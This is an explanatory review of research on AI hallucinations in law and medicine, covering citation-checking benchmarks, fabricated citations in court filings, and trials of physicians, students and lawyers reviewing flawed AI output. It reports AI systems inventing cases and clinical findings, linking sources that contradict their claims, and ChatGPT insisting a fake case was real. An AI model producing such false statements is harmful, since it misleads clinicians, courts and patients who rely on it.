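In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used real court filings to divide false citations into five kinds, and built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts to test whether AI systems could find them. The table lists the five kinds roughly by how much work they require of a human reader, with the share that two of the systems caught.

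| Kind of error | Example from the benchmark | What a reader must do | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | Look up the citation | 100% | 94% |
| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson* | Look it up and compare names | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | Page 514 becomes page 511 | Open a copy with page numbers | 53% | 4% |
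| False quotation | "falls within" becomes "resides within" | Search the opinion for the words | 95% | 72% |
| Misdescribed source | A holding acquires a limit to Kansas law | Read and understand the opinion | 83% | 66% |

The systems did worst on wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often lack the official pagination. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription would find this one of the easier errors to catch.

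A false quotation can be hard to suspect when it fits the decision it is attributed to. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on the inherent power of courts to punish bad-faith conduct. *Chambers* is a leading Supreme Court decision on that power, but it does not contain the quoted sentence. A reader who knew *Chambers* well might have been less likely to check the quotation than one who had never heard of the case.

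A misdescribed source is the hardest to catch, because every detail a database can verify is correct. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about what plaintiffs must show in a defamation claim. The name, volume and page were right, but the opinion contains no such rule. A reader has to read the opinion to discover that, and be confident enough to conclude that the rule is absent.

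An opponent is the person most likely to check a legal filing against the cases it cites. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute about medication coverage in the military health programme, a government lawyer filed a response with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. One of the errors concerned a real appeals court decision about a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. Fivehouse pointed out the errors in his reply, and the court checked and agreed with him.

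### What the benchmark measures

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 of their excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 were statements of what a case had decided, which language models had written for an earlier study. That study labelled a statement sound if a model gave consistent answers, and 115 of the 300 passed. When Liu and colleagues checked all 300 on Westlaw, only 42 were right. At least 73 statements were therefore consistent but wrong, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

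The systems had to mark the false passages in each excerpt. Recall, or catch rate, is the share of false passages a system marks. Precision is the share of its marks that are correct. GPT-5, with access to a legal database and the web, reached 84.4% recall and 40.8% precision. For every 100 false passages, it found about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms.

The F1 score combines the two measures into one number, which is high only if both are high. It is twice their product divided by their sum:

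F1 = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.550, or 55.0%

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best F1 score at 68.8%, with 76.1% precision and 62.8% recall. For every 100 errors, it raised about 20 false alarms and missed 37 errors, while GPT-5 missed 16. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a court clerk who has time to check false alarms might still prefer GPT-5, since an invented case that gets through can do more harm than an unnecessary search.

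Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the database, because 132 genuine citations in the test were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two thirds. Precision would also be lower on most real briefs, because they contain a smaller share of errors than the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations have one.

Liu and colleagues also ran the models without tools, leaving them only the excerpt and what they remembered of the case law. GPT-5's recall fell to 58.2%. Some of the planted errors were unusually easy, which may partly explain why recall was not lower. To create nonexistent cases, the researchers invented reporters such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which a California lawyer would immediately recognise as wrong. ChatGPT, by contrast, placed its invented *Varghese* case in the Federal Reporter, where a reader would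 expect to find it. The perfect score on nonexistent cases is therefore weak evidence that a model can spot a convincing invention without looking it up.

The old briefs contained more than ten human errors that nobody had noticed. Most were small slips, such as 216 F.3d 659 for 276 F.3d 659 or "Aherns" for "Ahrens". Unlike most invented citations, these often lead back to the real case. But one lawyer had quoted a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" when its words were "so abstract and sweeping". The researchers had planted the same kind of change as a machine error, and no reader could tell from the wording whether a person or a machine had made it.

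### Error rates over time

Legal research companies hoped that retrieval would solve the problem. Demir cites a preregistered 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, which found that commercial tools using retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Vendors had marketed some of these tools as hallucination-free. An earlier study had found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. Both results are out of date because the products have changed, but lawyers still run into the problem. In a federal case in October 2026, the person who wrote the filings admitted to relying on a Westlaw AI tool for legal propositions without checking them.

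Liu and colleagues tracked the trend in ordinary chatbots by giving eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents, based on real filings that contained invented citations. Each model had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and the team checked more than 8,000 citations in total. The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, invented only 1.23%, but the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The rise is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The study did not test any 2026 models.

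These figures count only citations to cases that do not exist or that carry the wrong name. Citing a real case for a point it does not support counted as correct, so the true error rates are higher by an unknown amount. Such errors are common in practice; Demir notes that misdescribed sources appear in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on one public list.

Newer models also cite less familiar cases. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations each, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Lawyers reading a GPT-3.5 draft could have been suspicious of any case they didn't recognise. With later models, many genuine cases are also unfamiliar, and each document has more citations to check.

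### Medical references and notes

Medical references show the same shift from obvious errors to subtle ones. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a test of five models on 1,200 medical questions. The researchers split each answer into single statements and had an adapted version of GPT-4 check each one against the sources that the tested model had given. The checker agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

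Four of the five models often gave web addresses that did not work, which readers can discover by clicking on them. The fifth, GPT-4 with retrieval, gave working links, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements. In one answer it stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and linked to a paper that found the opposite. In another it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic devices, which use less energy.

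An unsupported statement may still be true, and the dose may well be right for the older device, but the link is misleading because readers would expect to be able to confirm the dose there. A cardiologist might notice the mismatch, but a patient who clicked would find a genuine medical page about defibrillators. Results were worst for patients' questions. The sources fully supported only 30% of the answers that GPT-4 with retrieval gave to questions based on a Reddit forum. These models are now old, so the percentages are of historical interest, but a working link to the wrong evidence is still as hard to notice.

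A clinical note is even harder to check because it rarely cites sources. Suppose an AI scribe adds "denies chest pain" to the record of a visit at which nobody mentioned chest pain. Physicians write that phrase constantly, so it doesn't look odd. The next physician might question an invented rare disease, but an invented normal finding fits what they expect to read. It can therefore do more damage if it persuades someone that a colleague has already asked about chest pain.

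Small changes of meaning are equally hard to notice. When a summary turns "edema" into "leg swelling", as in the example from Kim, Jeong and colleagues, a reader would have to compare the summary with the source to catch the change.

If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the scribe leaves it out, every sentence in the note can still be true. Catch rates don't measure such omissions, because there is no false statement for a reader to flag. A compulsory allergy field would help, since seeing it empty prompts someone to ask. But it can also lead the model to write "none known", which turns the omission into a confabulation.

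Legal drafts have omissions too. Schwartz asked ChatGPT only for cases that supported his argument. A brief written that way could describe real cases accurately and still leave out the decision that defeats the argument. CourtListener can confirm that a case exists but, as Liu and colleagues point out, not whether it is still good law.

### Telltale signs of AI drafting

Readers can recognise some documents as AI-written. In *Livevideo.AI Corp v. Redstone*, a federal lawsuit against the media executive Shari Redstone and others, the plaintiff's lawyer let other people file papers under his name. In February 2025, Magistrate Judge Moses (2025) warned him not to let this happen again with documents he had not written, reviewed or authorised.

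The National Law Review reports that in August 2025, Moses found odd formatting, jumbled sentences and random quotations from irrelevant cases in one of the plaintiff's papers. She also pointed to "telltale signs" of an AI tool, in particular a leftover line that introduced "a revised and more coherent version of the text". She took the signs as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duty to check what went out under his name, and recommended penalties for that rather than for using AI. Judge Ho adopted her recommendations in September.

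In June 2026, Ho found that nearly all of the plaintiff's new motions bore the "hallmarks" of AI fabrication, and ordered payment of $85,056 in legal fees and costs. The hallmarks included nonexistent cases, formatting unchanged from an AI platform, and remnants of prompts. Citing a nonexistent case is itself a false statement, but someone had to search for the case to discover that it didn't exist. The formatting and prompt remnants are visible at a glance, but they show only that software produced the text and that nobody cleaned it up.

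The leftover line in the August ruling illustrates the difference: it accurately described what the software had done, while the quotations around it could have been genuine or invented. A judge who sees such a line has good reason to check every citation in the document, because the person who filed it evidently did not read it, but the line does not show which ones are fabricated. A document without such a line may also contain invented citations. LoDuca read the *Mata* brief for flow and grammar, and someone reading that way would probably delete a stray chatbot line but leave *Varghese* in place.

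## Experiments with physicians and medical students

Physicians know which findings go with which diseases, so a wrong diagnosis may seem odd to them even when its wording seems normal. Researchers test this by giving physicians or students AI advice that is partly wrong and measuring how closely their answers follow it. Most of these experiments record whether people adopted a wrong answer, not whether they flagged it, so few measure how often people catch errors.

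### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They were free to read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case and to consult ordinary reference sources. A random half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half got recommendations without planted errors. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

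The group with planted errors averaged 73.3%, and the other group averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors and 90.5% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the first group came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those three cases as the control group did, the whole gap comes from the three flawed cases, where it would be 28 points. Under the same assumption, the first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the flawed cases, so wrong first choices rose from about one in ten to nearly four in ten. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice had no effect on the others, those who consulted it scored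 about 40 points lower on the flawed cases. These are estimates from group averages, and they would be too high if the bad advice also made physicians less likely to follow the good advice.

The trial had no group that worked without AI. A physician who spotted every planted error and ignored it would still have missed the help that the control group got on those cases. Some of the gap may therefore be lost benefit, and the trial cannot show how the physicians would have done if ChatGPT had simply said "I don't know". (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, went on to test a remedy.)

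Planted wrong diagnoses also differ from natural confabulations. Here the researchers planted errors in cases that physicians mostly solved when given sound advice. A model's natural errors occur where it lacks knowledge, which may be in the rare or ambiguous cases where the physician is also unsure, so physicians might find them harder to reject than planted ones. Some natural errors, however, are absurd and might be easier to reject than planted errors, which researchers choose to be plausible.

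### Fluent explanations for laypeople and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) studied a wider range of readers. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They judged each photograph once with and once without help from an AI image classifier, which was wrong about two of the 12.

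The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of help. One group saw only the classifier's answer and its confidence. A second saw a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the answer, and a third saw similar pictures with the same diagnosis. The fourth read a prose explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for it whether it was right or wrong.

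| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

A wrong answer without an explanation caused a loss of 14.6 points, and adding an explanation increased the loss by 6.5 points. After adjustment, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss at 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Fluent writing therefore probably makes wrong advice more harmful to laypeople, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

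On average the written explanations still helped, because the AI was usually right. Ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 average a gain of about 7.7 points per photograph ((134 − 42.2)/12). If the gains and losses stayed the same at other error rates, the explanations would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

The misleading explanations rarely contained invented signs. One explanation for a false diagnosis of melanoma was that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a kind of mole that often looks irregular. The explanation gave this sign too much weight, but a layperson who checked it would have found asymmetry listed as a warning sign of melanoma in any leaflet on skin cancer.

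Laypeople were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. A poor prose explanation improved people's accuracy more than a poor heat map or a poor set of pictures did when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the prose made people's confidence less closely related to their accuracy.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three diagnoses from a photograph alone. The correct answer was one of 34 skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the photographs without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points when they had its help. Wrong AI answers made almost no difference to their accuracy, whatever the format.

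Written explanations from the AI improved the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, and the AI's answer alone improved it by 25.8 points, though the difference could be due to chance. The explanations also helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead researcher's department, describes expertise as a firewall. The physicians' steady accuracy is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because they started at 11.5% and could not have lost 21 points. The laypeople chose between two options and started at about 70%, so their accuracy had much further to fall. Xu and colleagues warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

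For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only about photographs on which the AI was also right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Students therefore seem more vulnerable than physicians, but neither group can be compared directly with the laypeople, who had a different task.

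Even the comparison with students mixes resistance to bad advice with knowledge of skin disease. If the AI is wrong about two photographs that are as hard as the rest, a physician of average skill who never looks at its answers has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting both wrong. Most such physicians would therefore count as deferential without having seen the AI's answers. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants did worst without AI, since people who know less dermatology are more likely to fall into that category.

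### Students' confidence in wrong answers

A student who adopts a wrong answer but feels unsure of it may still look it up. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested whether students feel less sure of the wrong answers they adopt. They randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. The students had not yet begun clinical training and, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, answered 25 clinical items from the US medical licensing examination.

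Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. In the misleading group, confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, so these students could not have relied on it to decide which answers to check.

The group without explanations shows roughly what happens when an AI system offers nothing. Students in that group did better than students who got a plausible but false explanation, so abstaining would have been better for the second group. The trial found no benefit from correct explanations, but that result is less certain, because the laypeople in Xu's study gained a good deal from them and a trial with 111 students could miss a modest gain.

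In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) looked at whether students can tell when a chatbot has misled them. After a lecture on the strengths and limits of AI, 185 second-year students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students, less accurate for 26 and equally accurate for 94.

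The students also rated how much the chatbot had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. The students noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but their ratings did not show whether the change was for the better. Every student had access to the chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and some might have revised their rankings on a second look without it.

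*Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* cites a study in which more than a third of advanced students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

### Errors the models made themselves

Some researchers leave a model's own errors in place. This brings the experiment closer to practice, but when a physician and a model give the same wrong diagnosis, it is hard to tell whether the physician followed the model or made the same mistake independently.

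In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to separate the two. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant followed all the consultations and suggested diagnoses, but the physicians saw its suggestions only in a random selection of them.

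When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% if it was hidden. Agreement with hidden suggestions was coincidental, so if both figures are accurate, about 70% of the agreement with visible errors would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance. The odds of agreement were 2.08 times as high with visible suggestions, but the 95% interval ran from 0.89 to 5.19, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

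The hidden suggestions are also relevant to the difference between planted and natural errors, because in more than a third of the cases where the model failed, an unaided physician failed in the same way. Cusacovich and colleagues had picked difficult cases, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary practice. On balance, the assistant helped physicians, raising the share of consultations in which their top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

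*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger sample, 101 American radiologists, but used no hidden suggestions. The radiologists typed a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, which consisted of a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

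The group that saw step-by-step reasoning did best, 12.2 points above the group without AI and 7.2 above the group that saw little more than a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for the wrong diagnoses do not support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% if they saw little explanation. The reasoning may instead have helped them accept correct answers. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases compared with 75%).

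Radiologists who saw the ranked list agreed with a wrong first entry far more often, 63% to 80% of the time. This may be surprising, because physicians use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. However, the figures come from few cases. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list format, five with the plain format and four with step-by-step reasoning, and these were not always the same cases. One or two especially plausible errors could account for much of the difference.

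Physicians would most want help with rare diseases, which are also where a model is most likely to lack knowledge. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels from recent residents to consultant haematologists. Each read five real admission records of patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians wrote down a diagnosis, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and answered a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

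The suggestions improved the answers of the recent residents and of senior physicians from other fields enough that these groups no longer differed significantly from the blood specialists. The specialists, who had started higher, did not improve significantly. Seeing the model's reasoning did not significantly improve any group's answers further.

Yu and colleagues also report that wrong output misled the physicians. When the correct disease was missing from the ten suggestions, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times as high as when the list contained it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure counts unchanged answers together with worse ones. A list without the correct disease can hardly help a physician find it, so one would expect no improvement even from a physician who recognized that every suggestion was wrong. The 95%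 interval, from about 6 to 5,868, also leaves the size of the effect almost unknown.

The researchers revealed the true diagnosis before they asked the physicians to rate how useful the output was. The physicians gave lower ratings when the correct disease was missing, but these ratings do not show that they had detected the errors themselves.

### A cardiology trial with natural hallucinations

The experiments described so far concern wrong diagnoses, which a model may reach by faulty reasoning from accurate facts. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) also recorded invented findings. It tested AMIE, an experimental Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with nine general cardiologists at Stanford, using data from 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of the cardiologists assessed each patient's test results,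 and one of the two, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and question AMIE in a chat. Both had the original scans and recordings as well as the written reports.

In 98 of the 107 cases, the cardiologist who used AMIE noticed no hallucination. In seven cases (6.5%), the cardiologist reported one that was likely to be clinically significant. AMIE assumed a patient's sex when the record did not give it, and confused measurements of the aorta during exercise with measurements at rest. It also reported left ventricular hypertrabeculation, an excess of muscle strands inside the heart's main pumping chamber, although the imaging report did not mention it.

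When the cardiologist asked about the muscle strands, AMIE withdrew the finding, whereas ChatGPT had told Schwartz that *Varghese* was real when he asked. AMIE could check the imaging report. In either case, asking helps only a reader who already suspects an error.

O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists who oversee such a system identify most of its hallucinations. The trial does not establish this, because the cardiologists themselves counted the hallucinations. If they missed every hallucination in a case, the results would show that case as having none. To calculate the share they caught, someone else would have had to compare all of AMIE's text with the records. The cardiologists also had more reason than usual to be alert, because a form asked them after each case whether the AI had hallucinated.

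A better sign of safety comes from specialists in inherited heart disease, who compared the final assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others. Any invented content that remained in the assessments did not cancel out the benefit for these patients. The result applies to physicians who had the complete test results and a system tuned to this specialty.

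One of AMIE's errors shows how a gap in knowledge can become a false statement. Two tests gave different values for how much blood a patient's heart pumped with each beat, and AMIE concluded that one result must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests. The cardiologist found this in the chart, but AMIE could not see the chart or the test dates. An honest answer would have been that the values differed and that the dates might explain why.

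### Reviewing drafted messages and notes

Physicians increasingly review text that an AI system has drafted for them, such as replies to patients. This task is closer to proofreading than to diagnosis. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in drafted replies and had physicians review them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors. This is surprising because an omission leaves no false sentence to notice. But both rates could be low, so the comparison does not show that physicians are good at finding either.

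AI systems, by contrast, detect added or altered facts more reliably than omissions. Fox and colleagues gave several systems pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single fact, along with the transcript of the consultation. The systems scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. If physicians do catch both kinds of error equally well, a hospital that relied on an automatic checker would still need physicians to check for omissions.

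*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that physicians in early clinic pilots used few of the replies AI drafted for them and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending. Editing shows that a physician read the draft, but the edits may change only its length or tone.

### When expertise protects

The physicians in Xu's experiment maintained their accuracy when given wrong advice, while those in the Qazi trial became less accurate. Experiments with image-reading tools also have mixed results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and students judged photographs of eardrums for signs of infection, with suggestions attributed to an AI system that did not exist. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

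Dratsch and colleagues found the opposite with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones.

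Differences in the tasks explain part of the conflict. Xu's physicians had low accuracy to begin with, so it could not fall much, whereas the very experienced mammogram readers had high accuracy that could fall a lot. But the most experienced physicians in the eardrum study were also the most accurate, and they still resisted the wrong suggestions. Image readers' reliance on a trusted product is not the only explanation either. McKnight's Senior Living reports an older experiment in which clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased image model. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement.

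Familiarity with the task does not reliably predict resistance either. Primary care physicians see ear infections every day, which may be why the experienced ones trusted their own judgment. Specialists read mammograms just as routinely, yet they followed many wrong suggestions. Their experience with the tool may have made them more likely to do so, because its first ten suggestions were all correct, a choice made to build trust. Users of a hospital system that has been right for months will have seen many more correct suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues' results do not show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, since all readers saw them.

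Xu and colleagues did vary the order of presentation. Half of their participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the answer first. Among physicians who read written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Among laypeople it was 8.4 points higher on average across the four formats, but this difference was not significant after adjustment. Final accuracy hardly differed between the two orders in either group. Columbia DBMI presents the order effect as a clear weak point in physicians' resistance, but the published paper's abstract, as listed by Stanford University, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The cautious wording is more appropriate because the measure of deference has the weakness described above.

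There is still good reason to expect order to matter. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. A physician who reads the AI's answer before thinking about the case is temporarily in the non-expert's position. But forming an opinion first protects a physician only to the extent that the opinion is well founded. Hayden's students committed to a ranking before they opened the chatbot, and 26 of them still switched to a worse one.

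Lack of time is a less likely explanation for these trials' results, although it may matter a great deal on a ward. Qazi's physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and could use reference sources, but their accuracy still fell. Consultations with the Spanish assistant took 10.7% longer than those without it, so the physicians did not simply accept its answer and move on. A proper test would give some physicians less time than others, and none of these experiments did so.

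The readers also differed in what they could check the advice against. The cardiologists in the AMIE study could open the imaging report and see that it mentioned no excess muscle strands, whereas the physicians in Xu's study had only one photograph and their memory. A written case gives a reader somewhat more to check, but it seldom contains a line that proves a diagnosis wrong. Expertise seems to protect physicians best when they can reach their own answer or know where in the record to look. Checking a patient's chart refutes a confabulated finding more easily than a plausible diagnosis, unless an AI scribe wrote the chart.

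There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where researchers used a classifier to try to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by physicians who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this method would not detect a physician who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty patients, because that would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

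## How lawyers and law students respond to fabricated content

Lawyers can look up almost every authority that a brief cites, unlike physicians who must judge a diagnosis from one photograph. Whether lawyers catch a fabrication therefore depends more on whether they open the sources and how far they read than on how the text reads. Researchers have studied how lawyers respond to fabrications much less than they have studied physicians' use of AI. The main evidence is one classroom study, one randomised trial with law students, and the explanations lawyers gave after courts caught them.

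### Trained students at Wollongong

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, had students in an elective course write a policy submission about self-driving vehicles. They could use generative AI if they supported its output with credible sources and described how they had used it. In class they practised writing prompts and verifying answers, and received feedback. Of the 72 students enrolled, 28 agreed to let him study their assignments.

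Alimardani reports in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, that wholly invented sources were rare. More often, students cited a real source for something it did not say. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to 9 out of 10 cars in urban areas. The source said that shared self-driving taxis could do this in a mid-sized European city if combined with high-capacity public transport. Another student wrote that Caterpillar's driverless trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material in 2021–22, but the source gave the tonnage without mentioning that period. Anyone who searched either source for the number would have found it and might have missed the error.

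Alimardani missed several errors at first. He found them only because he spent several hours on each assignment for the study, checking every claim against its source. In the University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*, he says he suspects many other teachers have overlooked similar errors.

He attributes the students' lapses to what he calls "verification drift". Users start out cautious because they know the model can be wrong. As they read on, they come to believe they no longer need to check, because the model's tone is authoritative and the details around each error are accurate.

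The study did not test this explanation. Alimardani saw the finished assignments and the students' notes, but could not see when the students checked each source. A student who ran out of time, or who never meant to check, could have handed in the same paper. To observe drift, a researcher would have to record when students open their sources and see whether they do so less often as they work.

*Borderline disaster* (Alimardani, 2025) concludes that instruction and guided practice alone may not be enough. The sample of 28 volunteers is small but supports this conclusion, since some of them submitted false claims despite the training. But the study had no untrained group, so it cannot rule out that the training prevented many other errors. It also cannot show what share of invented sources the students caught. Invented sources may have been rare because students removed them or because the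 models produced few.

Encountering fabricated citations may do more than training to make law students check their sources. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students, 71.1% of whom had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. On a five-point scale of how often they checked citations by hand, students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated themselves 4.2 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, and frequent checking could be the cause rather than the effect, because students who check more will find more fabrications.

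Lawyers do not always learn from experience with fabricated cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that he would not cite invented cases again, then cited more in the next sentence. In the same article, the psychologist Sophie Nightingale points out that people who do not check an answer never learn that it was wrong, so they have no reason to doubt the next one. This could increase their trust even if the model's tone had no effect.

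### A randomised trial of two AI tools

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues had law students complete six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as writing a persuasive letter, analysing a complaint and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. The study compared work done without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers), and with Vincent AI (a legal tool from vLex that uses retrieval).

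The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), says that each student did two tasks under each of three conditions. Three groups went through the conditions in different orders, so every task had students working under all three. Law professors graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and students reported how long they took.

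LawNext (2025) gives results for 127 students. The gains in quality apply to four of the six tasks and the time savings to five.

| Condition | Hallucinations in finished work | Gain in quality | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Roughly as many as with Vincent AI | – | – |
| Vincent AI | 3 | 8–15% | 14–37% |
| o1-preview | 11 | 10–28% | 12–28% |

The counts of 3 hallucinations with Vincent and 11 with o1-preview include every kind of hallucination, so the number of invented citations may be lower. If every student finished every task, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work, with one hallucination in about 85 pieces with Vincent and one in about 23 with o1-preview. The difference could still be due to chance. If both tools led to hallucinations equally often and the hallucinations were independent, 14 of them would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time.

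The trial's abstract says that students hallucinated about as often with Vincent as without AI, but *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from Vincent's maker, vLex, says they did so less often with Vincent. With only three errors in the Vincent group, a small difference would mean little. Clio, which now sells Vincent, reports in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* that the published version of the trial covers 137 students.

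The trial counted errors in the finished work but not in the tools' answers, so it also does not measure how well students catch errors. Students who used Vincent may have removed many fabrications or met hardly any. Comparing each student's chat log with the final document would show which happened.

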